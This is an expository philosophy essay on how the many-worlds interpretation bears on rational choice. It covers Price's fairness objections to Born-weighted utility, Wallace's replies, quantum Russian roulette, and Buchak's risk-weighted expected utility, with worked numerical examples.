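Price imagines that a shark bites off his right leg. Surgeons offer to make a mirror-image copy of his left leg to replace the missing one. He might lose the other leg or die under the anaesthetic, but the risks are small and it seems rational to consent. On the way to the clinic, he learns that the surgeons will actually copy his whole body, remove the copy's one good leg and attach it to Price. The copy will wake up in another ward with no legs. When he complains, the staff will show him the consent form as proof that he accepted the risk.

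Price is much less happy to gain a leg when his twin is harmed than when he only risks harm to himself. He is no happier if he is certain to be the one with the legs, or if he learns that the other ward is in a different branch with a very low weight. In the many-worlds picture, every risky operation produces an unlucky patient like the twin.

The example suggests that gains in some branches don't cancel a loss in another. In a weighted sum they can, since small benefits to enough people always outweigh a large loss to one. Critics have long made this objection to such sums in discussions of distributive justice, the fair division of benefits and burdens among people. Most people think it's wrong to push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway tram, even if his death saves several passengers. If an agent's successors are a group of people, the same objection applies to sacrificing one of them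 for the others.

Price suggests some principles an agent could adopt instead of maximising a sum. It could refuse to knowingly let any successor fall below a set minimum for the sake of modest benefits to others. It could treat unequal good luck as less objectionable than unequal bad luck, and so buy a lottery ticket that leaves most successors with a trivial loss and one with the jackpot. Or it could accept having fewer successors if they had better lives. He offers these as illustrations and admits that they are far from a unified policy.

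In another of Price's examples, a parent can leave $1,000 to each of seven children, or $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh. The unequal will makes six children better off and none worse off, but Price says many of us would think it worse because it is unjust. An agent that felt this way about seven branches would violate diachronic consistency, which requires it to prefer a plan that some of its successors prefer and none opposes.

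The judgement may not carry over from children to branches. The seventh child may find out about the will and conclude that the parent loved the others more. Successors in different branches never meet, and the agent needn't have a favourite. So the example supports Price only if inequality is bad in itself, even among people who can never have contact.

### Two rules that agree on sure outcomes

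We can make preferences like Price's precise in several ways. One rule, which appeared earlier as a possible translation, values a future by its worst branch. Another takes the Born-weighted sum and subtracts a penalty for the spread between branches. For an act that leaves x in branches of combined weight w and y in the rest, the second rule could be

V = w·u(x) + (1 − w)·u(y) − c·w(1 − w)·|u(x) − u(y)|,

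where c measures how much the agent dislikes inequality between branches. The table applies these rules to the running example, with the utility of $50 still at 0.4. The columns in the middle are for acts that leave $100 with the stated weight and nothing elsewhere.

| Rule | Sure $50 | $100 with weight 0.5 | $100 with weight 0.9 | Sure $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born-weighted sum | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
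| Worst branch | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Spread penalty, c = 1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Spread penalty, c = 7 | 0.4 | −1.25 | 0.27 | 1 |

Like the worst-branch rule, the spread penalty preserves the agent's old ranking of sure outcomes, because a future with the same amount of money in every branch has no spread to penalise. But only the Born-weighted sum preserves the agent's old willingness to take a 50% chance of $100 over a sure $50.

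Suppose, for simplicity, that each dollar is worth one unit of utility and that the seven children are seven branches of equal weight. The unequal will raises the average by about $85.71, and its spread is (6/7) × (1/7) × $100, or about $12.24. The agent therefore agrees with Price and prefers the equal will only if c is greater than 7. That is a very strong dislike of inequality, since even at c = 7 the agent would rather have nothing in every branch than $100 in half of them. An agent can care about spread without sharing Price's view of the will. If its c is 1 or less, it never prefers to take money away from some successors without giving any to others.

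*One world versus many* (Kent, 2009) discusses several more rules. Kent calls an agent that maximises the value of its worst branch a "Price-Rawlsian", after Price and the political philosopher John Rawls, and one that maximises the value of its best branch a "future self elitist". Both rules are hard to apply because the agent must search for extreme outcomes in branches of very low weight. If Mandolesi is right that every real act leaves some weight on every kind of outcome, all acts have equally terrible worst branches, and the Price-Rawlsian can't choose between them.

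Kent's percentile rules avoid this. An agent that uses the 5th percentile, for example, ignores the worst branches up to a combined weight of 5% and makes the worst remaining branch as good as possible. The rule uses branch weights but doesn't average over them. Kent thinks it may be easier to follow than the Born rule. A branch with a weight of 10⁻²⁵ and a utility of −10³⁰ lowers the Born-weighted sum by 100,000, so anyone who applied the Born rule strictly would have to look for remote catastrophes before making even a small bet.

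Percentile rules also have a weakness. Kent imagines an agent being offered money for each unit of time it spends in a dangerous radiation field. Suppose each second kills the agent in one ten-thousandth of its remaining branches by weight. An agent that uses the 5th percentile will accept the offer for one second, and then for each second after that. But it will refuse to commit to an hour, which would kill it in about 30% of its branches. Kent accepts that this violates diachronic consistency, but replies that the rule works well enough for separate decisions once the agent has settled how long a period each decision covers.

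### Wallace's reply

Wallace answers that Price's rule is too vague to assess, and that the natural ways of making it precise don't threaten the theorem. An agent troubled by unlucky successors can lower the utility of both bad and good outcomes. It will then refuse many of the trades Price objects to while still weighting branches by the Born rule. Wallace allows that learning about many worlds might lead someone to change their utilities in this way, though he isn't inclined to himself.

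A stricter agent might hold that no benefit justifies any weight of torture, however small. It would prefer $100 to $50, but would choose the $50 over any act that left a successor in torture and gave all the others $100. Its preference for the $100 reverses as soon as the weight of torture rises above zero, which violates solution continuity. Wallace considers the physical case for continuity very strong, but adds that one could drop the axiom, give torture an infinitely negative utility and keep the Born rule, though the mathematics would be more complicated. Such an agent would always choose the act with the least weight of torture, regardless of what else it gave up.

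Changing the utilities may be enough for the swimmer, who can assign a much lower utility to losing his legs than he used to. It isn't enough in the case of the seven children, because any Born-weighted sum of utilities is higher for the unequal will as long as $1,100 is better than $1,000. Price also objects that the axioms assume an agent's utilities concern what happens inside branches, so they don't fit an agent that cares about fairness between branches.

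Wallace's answer to a related proposal shows how he might respond. The philosopher Adam Elga suggested in a 2004 seminar that an agent could value variety among its successors. For example, a student who prefers physics to history might most prefer a future in which one successor studies physics and another studies history. Wallace asks what stops the successor who got history from switching to physics, since the switch wouldn't hurt anyone in the other branch. If the successor would switch, the student is in conflict with their future self. If not, the successor must value studying history as the result of the process that assigned it more than studying physics in defiance of that process, so we should count history assigned this way as a different reward from history alone. The same reasoning applies to someone who tosses an ordinary coin because they find it comforting not to have to decide.

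This could work for the will too, if a successor with $1,100 thought its money was worth less because another successor had only $1,000. But a successor who no longer cares about the other branches will be glad of the extra $100. The disagreement is then about whether an agent may care about something its successors will stop caring about.

Kent thinks a person's preferences may concern the whole set of branches. He can consistently want the future to include one copy of himself who is a king and another who is a beggar, while knowing that the beggar would try to become a king. The beggar will mind his poverty more than he values the variety, but Kent's present self still finds the variety appealing. Kent also suggests that a society might settle political disagreements by developing in different ways in different branches.

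*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* (2025) defends Wallace against the philosopher Tim Maudlin's version of the student example. A student who wants to study both subjects has little reason to be satisfied when each successor studies only one. The paper appeals to the physicist Sean Carroll's remark that a million dollars in one branch doesn't make up for losing a dollar in another, because the winner and the loser are by then different people. That principle supports Price's concern for the unlucky, but it also makes variety across branches less attractive.

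### Whose losses they are, and how much they weigh

Price reports another objection that Greaves raised at a conference in 2007. Distributive justice concerns gains and losses to different people, but everyone who gains or loses in a many-worlds bet is the agent, as in an ordinary gamble. Perhaps the agent may therefore trade off their interests as people do with their own. Price replies that decision theory requires only the self who makes the choice, and that this self can care about anyone. His swimmer example makes the reply more persuasive, because the twin remembers signing the form and seems to have as good a claim as the other patient to be the person who signed it.

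Greaves could fall back on the caring measure. Price doubts that it matters whether there is "less of" a victim, and adds that rules against deliberately harming one person to benefit others don't usually depend even on how often the harm happens.

Defenders of the Born rule also ask what the alternative is, given that nobody can count branches. Price thinks this question assumes that the agent must use some numerical measure. On a view he calls Outcome Egalitarianism, every outcome that occurs has the same kind of claim on the agent's attention, and the agent doesn't compare these claims by weight or by number of branches. The objection to counting therefore doesn't apply. But claims conflict in almost every bet, and the agent can't use this view to resolve them without adding something like the worst-branch rule.

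### A lottery that divides the good

*The MWI and Distributive Justice* (Papineau and Rowe 2023) sides with Wallace against Price but argues that fairness should still change some choices. In one example, Ann and Bill have a painful disease, and there is one dose of a drug each week. A dose spares Ann six units of pain or Bill four. Giving Ann every dose for a year would prevent 312 units of pain. Giving her 60% of the doses and Bill the rest would prevent only 270.4, but nearly everyone would think it fairer, and the fairness may be worth the extra pain.

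Now suppose the disease lasts one week and there is a single dose. Some philosophers favour a lottery that gives Ann a 60% chance and Bill a 40% chance. Papineau and Rowe reject this lottery if there is only one world, because it lowers the expected relief from 6 units to 5.2, and if Bill loses, he gains nothing from having had a chance. But in the many-worlds picture, a quantum lottery gives the drug to Ann in some branches and to Bill in others. Both get actual relief, so the lottery lets them share an otherwise indivisible dose. Papineau and Rowe think we should hold the lottery if that fairness is worth more than the 0.8 units lost.

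Papineau and Rowe's argument needs no change to the Born rule or to the value of pain relief, but it assumes that relief in one branch helps ensure that Bill is treated fairly in another. In the branches where Ann wins, Bill is in pain and gets no relief. He could ask what good another Bill's relief does him, just as Papineau and Rowe say that the loser of an ordinary lottery could ask what good the chance was. Anyone who thinks that gains in one branch can't make up for losses in another will find the quantum lottery only a little fairer than drawing straws.

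### Quantum Russian roulette

In quantum Russian roulette, which the physicist Euan Squires described in 1986, a measurement either kills the player instantly or leaves them unharmed. Suppose survivors win a large prize. Price mentions the game as a case in which an agent might accept fewer successors for the sake of better lives. An agent that played for this reason would know it would die in many branches and would consider the prize worth it.

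Others have defended the game on the ground that the player should expect to survive. Nobody experiences being dead, so every experience the player has afterwards will be in a branch with a survivor. Tegmark took this view in 1998, though he has since abandoned it. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* calls its supporters immortalists and their opponents, who include Carroll, Papineau and Wallace, mortalists. Mortalists hold that a rational agent considers all its future branches. Immortalists leave out the branches where it is dead and average over the rest:

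V = (sum of w·u over branches with a survivor) / (total w of those branches).

If ordinary life has a utility of 0, the prize 1 and death −1,000, the Born-weighted sum with equal weights for life and death is −499.5. A mortalist with these utilities will play only if the survivors' weight is above about 0.999. The immortalist values the game at 1 whether the survivors' weight is one half or one in a trillion.

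Nearly everyone prefers certain life to certain death, but the immortalist rule can't produce even this ranking, because there is nothing to average if the agent dies in every branch. An immortalist who adds this preference separately will treat survival in one trillionth of the branches as no worse than survival in all of them, but will treat death in every branch as a disaster.

The paper defends a narrower version of the rule that covers only the value an agent gets from its own experiences. Papineau pointed out that people can reasonably care about things they won't experience, such as what happens to their garden after they die. The narrower version allows for this by counting such concerns in every branch. The game is therefore still a terrible bet for anyone with friends or family, because those people will be bereaved in the branches where the player dies.

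Wallace's theorem seems to refute the immortalist. By the dominance lemma, an agent that prefers certain life to certain death must also prefer to give life more weight. The paper replies that the proof takes a list of possible rewards for granted, and immortalists deny that oblivion belongs on a self-interested agent's list. But an immortalist who avoids certain death out of self-interest has already included oblivion on that list.

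The paper also argues that mortalists such as Carroll can't show that immortalists are irrational without giving up some of the simplicity that attracted them to many worlds. They would have to add either a fact about which successor is really the agent or a principle about which values are rational. Mortalists could reply that they don't need to show that immortalists are irrational, because they can object to their own lives ending in some branches without claiming that everyone must.

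The paper suggests that if nothing settles the matter, we should ask which attitude people could live with. It imagines a society whose fusion reactors turn out to trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. The reactors should have destroyed the Earth many times over, and people conclude that they are alive only because some branches always survive. Shutting the reactors down at once would cause famine and war. The paper predicts that after decades of apparent safety, most people would become immortalists.

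This may be a good prediction about the survivors, but it is weak evidence about what to value, because people can grow used to the danger only in branches where nothing has gone wrong. The paper acknowledges that a bias towards expecting normal life could explain the change of mind, but proposes to treat the change as showing what people really prefer. One could say the same of anyone who stops worrying about a risk that hasn't yet harmed them.

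The reactors are also a special case because death coincides with the branching. If the player lived on for even a moment after the measurement, there would be two players who didn't yet know whether they would die, and a supporter of self-locating uncertainty would say that each should fear death in proportion to its usual probability. The paper doubts that such an interval always has definite boundaries, but limits its argument to cases where there is no interval.

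A separate dispute concerns what a player who survives many rounds should conclude. Papineau denies that survival is evidence for many worlds, because the theory guarantees that somebody survives, but not that "I" do. The paper replies that this distinction requires a fact about identity beyond the physical and psychological facts. It also compares Papineau's argument to a well-known objection to using many universes to explain why the constants of physics allow life, and notes that Papineau, Carroll and Wallace have all been sympathetic to that kind of explanation.

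### Survival in at least one branch

An agent might care more about humanity's survival than its own. Some people have proposed tying important decisions to quantum measurements so that humanity will survive in at least one branch. Suppose a government has to choose between two policies, one of which will lead to extinction, and has no idea which. If it picks one itself, there is an even chance that humanity survives in all the resulting branches or in none. If it lets an equal-weight measurement decide, humanity is certain to survive in branches that carry half the total weight.

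The expected weight of the surviving branches is one half either way, so an agent that follows the Born rule has no reason to prefer the measurement. The proposal appeals only to an agent who values going from no survival to some survival more than an equal increase when some branches already survive. People can feel this way about a family in danger, and would rather be sure of saving one child than take an even chance of saving all or none.

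Other preferences about the whole set of branches count against the proposal. Using the measurement guarantees that humanity dies out in some branch, while choosing a policy outright has an even chance of avoiding this. An agent that judges options by their worst branch would therefore choose outright, but Kent's future self elitist would use the measurement.

An agent that cared only about surviving in some branch would also be very tolerant of danger. It would have no objection to a gamble that Kent describes in an argument about evolution, in which a species accepts an even chance of extinction every year in return for an even chance of tripling its population. In the many-worlds picture, after 20 years the species survives in branches with a combined weight of about one in a million, where its population is about 3.5 billion times its original size.

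The main practical objection is that branches already differ a great deal. The random motion of molecules affects which genes a child inherits, so within a few generations different branches contain different people, who make different decisions. With so many branches, some will probably survive whatever the government does, and one more measurement is very unlikely to determine whether any survive. The proposal's supporters can answer that some dangers may be so hard to escape that nearly all branches have the same outcome, but then a single decision may not change that outcome either.

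The proposal does better if the agent also cares how much survives. Suppose the agent values survival by the square root of the surviving weight, and that 1% of the branches would adopt the other policy anyway. Picking a policy is worth either √0.99 or √0.01, an average of about 0.55. Using the measurement is worth √0.5, or about 0.71. The proposal can therefore withstand the objection, but only if the agent's values lie between the Born-weighted sum and a wish that humanity survive somewhere. If one policy is known to be safer, such an agent must also weigh the benefit of variety against the harm of sometimes choosing the worse policy.

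### Whether many worlds should change ethical choices

Many people who accept many worlds think it should make little difference to how we behave. In *Why the Many-Worlds Interpretation May Not Have Significant Ethical Implications*, Vinding responds to the philosopher David Pearce, who argues that drivers should be extremely cautious to minimise the number of branches in which they injure someone. Vinding thinks we should instead try to reduce suffering as much as possible across all branches, and that too much caution can increase it by making us less effective at preventing other harms. A small chance of a terrible accident is also just as worth avoiding if there is only one world.

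Vinding adds that a very large universe would raise the same issue without quantum mechanics. If space is big enough, it contains near-copies of us who suffer every accident we might have suffered. Anyone who doesn't think these copies should change how we drive has no reason to think quantum branches should.

These reasons are persuasive to someone who already wants to minimise expected suffering, but expected suffering is a weighted sum of the kind Price rejects. An agent that cares about the worst-off or about inequality could accept the comparison with a large universe and conclude that distant copies matter too. Vinding concedes that a wish to preserve common sense may have influenced his conclusion.

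Moorhouse, in *Ethics in Many Worlds*, agrees with part of this view. He thinks the usual arguments for playing quantum Russian roulette, or for worrying less about human extinction because some branches are safe, are mostly muddled. But he suspects that many worlds has a different and enormous implication. If branching multiplies the number of minds, a benefit is worth far more the later it comes. Suppose every world became ten worlds each day. A five-hour spa visit today would give one person five hours of pleasure, but a two-hour visit ten days from now would give ten billion people two hours each, so someone who wanted the most total pleasure should wait.

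A philosopher of physics whom Moorhouse consulted thought this conclusion depends on counting branches. If the branches' total weight stays constant as they divide, and welfare counts in proportion to weight, a later benefit is worth no more than an earlier one. Vinding reaches a similar conclusion from Tegmark's suggestion that branching adds no new worlds and only separates worlds that were alike until then. Moorhouse takes both replies seriously but isn't sure they succeed. If a mind is a pattern, many overlapping worlds might contain only one mind until they separate, much as a stack of identical transparencies shows a single picture. He thinks he is probably wrong but doesn't know why.

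Sean Carroll had long held that many worlds makes no moral difference, but he briefly doubted this during a conversation with the philosopher Lara Buchak. *Inequality Penalty*, a post on LessWrong, reproduces their exchange. Buchak asked whether he would rather give a hundred possible future Seans a million dollars each, or give 98 of them a million, one of them 20 million and one nothing. She thought he could reasonably give extra weight to the worst-off, knowing that only one of the hundred would be actual. Carroll realised that, on his own view, all hundred would be actual if a quantum device selected the outcome.

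He later returned to his earlier position. He said that a 1% chance of getting nothing should be treated the same way as one successor in a hundred getting nothing, and that none of the successors could complain, because they would all remember having made the choice. In Price's example, the staff give the legless twin the same answer when they show him the consent form, but Price doesn't find it satisfying. The post suggests that the opposite view, that it is wrong to create inequality between people at random, might rule out even tossing a coin to decide whether to give someone a present, if the branches are real.

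*Many Worlds and the Problems of Evil* considers the implications of many-worlds for feelings and character. On this view, someone who had to choose between two careers may take comfort in the branches where they chose the other one, and someone who suffers an improbable misfortune may take comfort in the many branches where it didn't happen.

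## Risk attitudes that agreement on sure outcomes leaves open

An agent that ignores how the branches compare with one another, accepts the Born rule and judges every act by a weighted average must still decide what to average. It could average dollars or some other measure of what the dollars are worth to it. Its ranking of sure outcomes is compatible with almost any such measure.

### Three agents with the same ranking

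Let u be a utility function that fits the agent's ranking of sure outcomes, and let g be any strictly increasing function. If u(x) is greater than u(y), then g(u(x)) is greater than g(u(y)), so g(u) ranks sure outcomes the same way u does.

Branching acts are different because their value is an average. Take an act that leaves x with weight w and y with weight 1 − w, and a sure outcome z that is equally good according to u, so that

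u(z) = w·u(x) + (1 − w)·u(y).

Under the new utilities, z is worth g(u(z)) and the act is worth w·g(u(x)) + (1 − w)·g(u(y)). If sums of money can vary continuously, these two values are equal for every such act only when g multiplies utilities by a positive number and adds a constant, which changes only the unit and zero point of the utility scale. Any other g makes the agent prefer either the branching act or the sure sum in at least one case where it used to find them equally good.

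The table shows three agents who prefer more money to less and follow the Born rule. Each considers an act that yields $100 and $0 in branches of equal weight.

| Utility of x dollars | Value of the act | Equally good sure sum | Choice between the act and a sure $40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 50 | $50 | the act |
| √x | 5 | $25 | the $40 |
| x² | 5,000 | $70.71 | the act |

If the sure amount were $60, only the agent with squared utility would turn it down. On a scale from 0 for nothing to 1 for $100, the three agents value $50 at 0.5, 0.71 and 0.25. The agent in the running example values $50 at 0.4, so it accepts slightly more risk than an agent that averages dollars.

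Economists call someone risk-averse about money if they prefer a sure sum to a gamble with the same average payoff. In expected utility theory, this happens when the person's utility curve is concave, meaning it flattens as the sum rises, as the square root does.

### What the Deutsch–Wallace theorem takes for granted

All three agents satisfy Wallace's axioms, so the theorem gives none of them a reason to change its preferences. Wallace derives an agent's utilities from its preferences among branching acts, so the agent must already have those preferences. If it finds a sure $50 as good as $100 with weight 0.71 and nothing on the other branches, its utility for $50 is 0.71. The theorem uses such utilities to determine how the agent must rank more complicated acts.

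Wallace explains that when decision theorists call one reward twice as valuable as another, they mean that a 50% chance of the first is as good as the second for certain. Under this definition, an agent can't first work out how much $50 is worth and then ask how much risk to take, because the two questions are the same. Kent adds that the arguments of Deutsch and Wallace put no bounds on utilities. They also don't determine whether any prize would be good enough to justify giving up nearly everything in nearly every branch.

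Wallace calls the utility function unique, which readers can easily take to mean more than it does. Two commenters discussed this under *Problems of the Deutsch-Wallace version of Many Worlds*, a LessWrong post by Mitchell_Porter (2011). After pragmatist summarised the theorem, Nisan asked whether it meant only that, given a ranking of rewards, one utility function combined with the Born rule reproduces the agent's choices. That would leave open whether another utility function could reproduce the same choices with different probabilities. In reply, pragmatist said the theorem rules this out.

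Nisan then pointed out that many utility functions fit any given ranking of rewards, so the ranking doesn't determine a unique one. The three agents in the table illustrate this. Nisan suggested that the theorem might instead start from a ranking of sequences of rewards, with diachronic consistency forcing the utilities of repeated rewards to add up. pragmatist agreed that uniqueness depends on diachronic consistency.

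Wallace's proof starts from an agent's ranking of branching acts, which already includes the agent's attitude to risk. Only one utility function fits that ranking, apart from the choice of zero and unit, so the proof doesn't need repeated rewards. Diachronic consistency lets Wallace replace the $50 in a complicated act with a branching act that the agent finds equally good when comparing the two on their own.

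In the same discussion, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had defended many worlds at length on the site, objected that he couldn't make a quantum coin flip come out differently by redefining his utility function. In reply, pragmatist said that Wallace derives the same probabilities whatever the agent's preferences among rewards. The agents in the table value the act differently, but they all give each result a weight of one half.

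### Caution without a concave utility

People may also be cautious for reasons unrelated to how much they value each extra dollar. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak imagines two people who prefer a sure $50 to a coin flip for $100 or nothing. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and doesn't have much else to buy. Bob would get as much pleasure from the second $50 as from the first, but he would rather guarantee himself $50 than risk getting nothing. Expected utility theory can represent both people's preferences only with concave utility functions.

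*Risk*, a textbook chapter, also calls this strange. Someone could value extra money less as they get richer and still love the thrill of a gamble, and someone who values every penny equally could still avoid risks.

Buchak cites a result by the economist Matthew Rabin which shows that the problem is more than a matter of interpretation. Suppose someone would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110, however rich they were. If they maximise expected utility with a concave utility function, they must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum. Many people would refuse the first bet, but hardly anyone would refuse the second however large the prize.

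Buchak's alternative is risk-weighted expected utility. It keeps utilities and probabilities and adds a function r, which represents how much the agent is willing to risk something worse for a chance of something better. If we list the outcomes x₁ to xₙ from worst to best, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, a gamble is worth

u(x₁) + r(p₂ + … + pₙ)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

The calculation starts with the worst outcome, which the agent is sure to equal or exceed. It then adds each possible improvement, weighted by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. The function r is continuous and increasing, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², improvements get less weight than their probability, so the agent is cautious even if it values every dollar equally. Such an agent would refuse Rabin's small bet,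 but would accept a coin flip between losing $1,000 and winning any amount over $3,000.

To apply the formula to branching acts, we use branch weights as the probabilities. With linear utility and squared weights, the act with $100 and $0 in branches of equal weight is worth 0.5² × $100, or $25, the same value the agent with square-root utility gave it. These two agents value every act that leaves $100 with weight w and nothing elsewhere at 100w² dollars, so we could not distinguish them by their choices among such acts and sure sums.

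### The conflict with diachronic consistency

They do disagree about some acts with three possible outcomes. The agent with linear utility and squared weights is indifferent between a sure $50 and an act that leaves $100 with weight 0.707 and nothing elsewhere, because 0.707² is one half. Now consider an act that leaves $100 and $50 in branches of equal weight. Its value is

50 + 0.5² × (100 − 50) = 62.5.

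Suppose each successor with $50 exchanges it for the act it finds equally good. The $100 then has a total weight of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.707, or about 0.854, and successors in the remaining branches get nothing. The value is now 0.854² × 100, or about 72.9.

Every successor is indifferent to the exchange, but the original agent thinks it is worth more than $10. This violates diachronic consistency, which requires the agent to be indifferent if all its successors are. The agent with square-root utility has no such conflict, since it values the original act at $72.9 both before and after the exchange.

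With a slightly worse offer, the successor and the original agent openly disagree. If the exchange gives a successor $100 in only 65% of its branches by weight, the successor values it at $42.25 and keeps the $50. The original agent would want it to accept, which would raise the value of the whole act from $62.50 to about $68. They disagree because the successor would be giving up a guaranteed $50, while for the original agent the exchange increases the total weight of the $100, which already occupies half the branches.

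Buchak's theory violates only one of Wallace's rationality axioms, diachronic consistency, at least for acts with finitely many rewards. The conflict is with the part of that axiom that Mandolesi compared to Independence. The value the theory assigns to an act changes smoothly with the weights and depends only on the total weight of each reward in the final state, so the agent doesn't care about extra branching or how the state was reached. An agent can give every branch its Born weight and still not maximise Born-weighted expected utility.

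Wallace mentions three alternatives to maximising expected utility when he introduces decision theory: squaring the probabilities, taking the logarithm of utility, and considering only the worst outcome. Taking logarithms before averaging only gives the agent a different utility function, so the theorem doesn't exclude it. The other two change how the agent combines outcomes.

### Whether such caution is rational

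Buchak's main argument is that choosing means to an end involves more than deciding how much each outcome is worth and how likely it is. Two people may agree on both and still disagree about whether to secure something moderately good or try for something better. Expected utility theory requires everyone to settle this the same way, but Buchak thinks a rational person may settle it either way.

The Allais paradox supports this view. Most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. They also prefer a sure $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. No utility function allows both preferences, because the first requires 0.1u($5m) + 0.01u($0) to be greater than 0.11u($1m) and the second requires it to be smaller.

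Buchak's theory allows both preferences. If nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and probabilities are squared, then in the first choice the 10% chance of $5 million is worth 0.02 and the 11% chance of $1 million is worth 0.0121. In the second, the sure million is worth 1 and the gamble 0.9901. The theory also supports the doubt Buchak raised with Carroll about his hundred future selves. If utility is linear in money and the weights are squared, giving each of them $1 million is worth $1 million. Giving 98 of them $1 million, one $20 million and one nothing has a higher average, $1.18 million, but is worth about $982,000.

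In a review of Buchak's *Risk and Rationality*, Arif Ahmed objects that such agents will pay to avoid useful information. Suppose a random whole number from 1 to 100 decides the Allais gamble: 1 pays nothing, 2 to 11 pay $5 million, and the rest pay $1 million. The agent prefers a sure $1 million. But if it learned the number was 11 or lower, it would take the gamble, which would then be worth 2 × (10/11)², or about 1.65. If it learned the number was higher, both options would pay $1 million. The agent would therefore pay a dollar not to find out before choosing. An expected utility maximiser who preferred the sure million would get it without paying.

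If a quantum measurement replaces the random number, the agent pays to stop its successors from learning which group of branches they are in. Such an agent resembles those in Wallace's objections who hire minders to control their future selves.

Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, gives two possible defences. In the first, the agent is a person extended over time, who can choose a plan and carry it out. Such a person can accept the information and still take the sure million, so they lose nothing. In the second, each stage of a person's life makes its own choices and can no more choose for later stages than for other people, so no stage ever had the option of getting both the free information and the sure million. Ahmed replies that an option is available to an agent who would take it if they wanted to, even if they know they won't.

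In the many-worlds picture, the second defence means treating one's successors as other people, which Wallace thinks makes agency impossible when branching never stops. The first defence may be easier to make than in a single world, because a successor who keeps to the original plan does so for the sake of a distribution of outcomes that all exist, including those in other branches. But the successor needs to know when the plan began. The choice that squared weights favour depends on whether we measure the weights from this morning or from last year, and constant branching provides no natural starting point.

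An agent's choices can also depend on whether it considers decisions singly or together. Thoma (2019), in *Risk aversion and the long run*, argues that under common assumptions, rational agents judge whole courses of action over time, and that Buchak's theory then recommends almost the same choices as expected utility theory. Suppose an agent with linear utility and squared weights chooses a hundred times between the $100-or-nothing act and a sure $40, with independent measurements. Considered singly, each $100-or-nothing act is worth $25, so the agent takes the $40 every time. But the total from a hundred such acts is close to $5,000 in most branches by weight. With squared weights, the hundred acts together are worth about $4,720, or $47 each, so an agent that considered them together would turn down the $40s. Thoma thinks that if the answer depends on how we group the decisions, the theory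 no longer describes a stable attitude to risk.

*Rational risk-aversion* (2024) objects that the theory violates Betweenness, the requirement that someone who finds two options equally good should find a random choice between them just as good. With linear utility and squared weights, a sure $50 and $100 with weight 0.707 are equally good, but letting an equal-weight measurement choose between them is worth only about $42.70. The paper also criticises expected utility theory, the orthodox position, as too restrictive.

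### Pettigrew's reply

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that we can describe Buchak's agents as maximising expected utility after all. As Buchak explains his proposal, we treat the same prize in different gambles as different outcomes. A prize's new utility in a gamble is the amount it contributes to the gamble's value in Buchak's formula, divided by the prize's probability. The probability-weighted average of these new utilities equals the gamble's original value.

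For the act that leaves $100 and $50 in branches of equal weight, squared weights give the $50 a weight of 0.75 and the $100 a weight of 0.25, so they contribute 37.5 and 25. Dividing by one half gives new utilities of 75 for the $50 and 50 for the $100. Their average is 62.5, which is correct, but the smaller prize now has the higher utility. Subtracting 50 from all the original utilities shouldn't change anything of substance, but it makes the new utilities 0 for the $50 and 25 for the $100, which reverses their order.

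Buchak grants that the proposal is consistent but calls the new utility a "muddle", because it mixes how much the agent values an outcome with the agent's attitude to risk. Wallace's theorem is a further obstacle, because Wallace assumes that, for any reward, an agent can receive it in every branch. No act can provide "$50 while half the branches have $100" in every branch, so this can't be one of the theorem's rewards. Wallace allows that a reward may include some facts about how it came about, but he says that decision theory couldn't get started if every outcome's value depended closely on its circumstances.

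Pettigrew also argues that expected utility gives better estimates of what acts are worth. In Buchak's illustration, one bet pays 100 units of utility if a fair coin lands heads, and another pays 100 if it lands tails. Each bet is worth 50 by ordinary expected utility, and 25 if the probabilities are squared. One bet will turn out to be worth 100 and the other nothing, so whichever way the coin lands, the squared errors add up to 5,000 for the estimates of 50 and 6,250 for the estimates of 25.

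Buchak replies that decision theory should rank acts as ways of achieving one's aims, which doesn't require estimating their actual results. A cautious person may also think it more important to be accurate about bad results than about good ones. Pettigrew's argument seems weaker still if many worlds is true, since an agent that knows the quantum state knows what will happen in every branch and has no single result left to estimate.

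### Extreme caution

Buchak requires r to lie between 0 and 1. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, shows that moving r to another finite range changes nothing of substance, but that an infinite range allows new attitudes to risk. For example, suppose that

R(w) = −ln(1 − w),

where w is the probability of doing at least a certain amount better than the worst outcome. As w approaches 1, R(w) grows without limit. The worst outcome therefore has infinite importance, as it does for an agent that judges an act by its worst branch.

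Unlike the simple worst-branch rule, Easwaran's version can distinguish $100 with weight 0.5 from $100 with weight 0.9. In his formula, the worst outcome common to both acts cancels out, leaving values of about 69 and 230. The agent therefore prefers the larger weight, although it would still prefer a sure $1 to either act. If every real act leaves some weight on the same terrible outcome, as Mandolesi's argument suggests, an agent with this attitude could still choose between acts.

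The attitude violates solution continuity, because the agent prefers a sure $50 to $100 with any weight below 1 but prefers a sure $100 to a sure $50. It also violates diachronic consistency. Suppose half the branches by weight contain nothing, and the successors in the other half can choose between a sure $50 and an act that leaves $100 in 90% of their branches. They will choose the $50 because it is guaranteed. But for the original agent, some branches will contain nothing whichever option they choose. It values the $50 at about 35 and the riskier option at about 60, so it wants them to take the risk.

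### Aversion to risk and aversion to inequality

For acts with two outcomes, squared weights give exactly the same values as the Born-weighted sum minus the spread penalty described earlier, with c = 1. In a single world, this formula describes someone who is cautious about which outcome they will get, but in many worlds, where every outcome occurs, it could equally describe someone who dislikes inequality between their successors. Ahmed suggests exploring the analogy between dividing one's concern among possible future selves and dividing goods among actual people, and in a many-worlds bet the future selves are actual people.

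Economists had already debated whether rules for choosing under risk also apply to dividing goods. In 1955, John Harsanyi proved that if individuals and society all satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is, then society's utility must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. Such a society can't object to unequal utilities as such, but it can still favour giving money to the poor, because an extra dollar usually adds more to a poor person's utility than to a rich person's.

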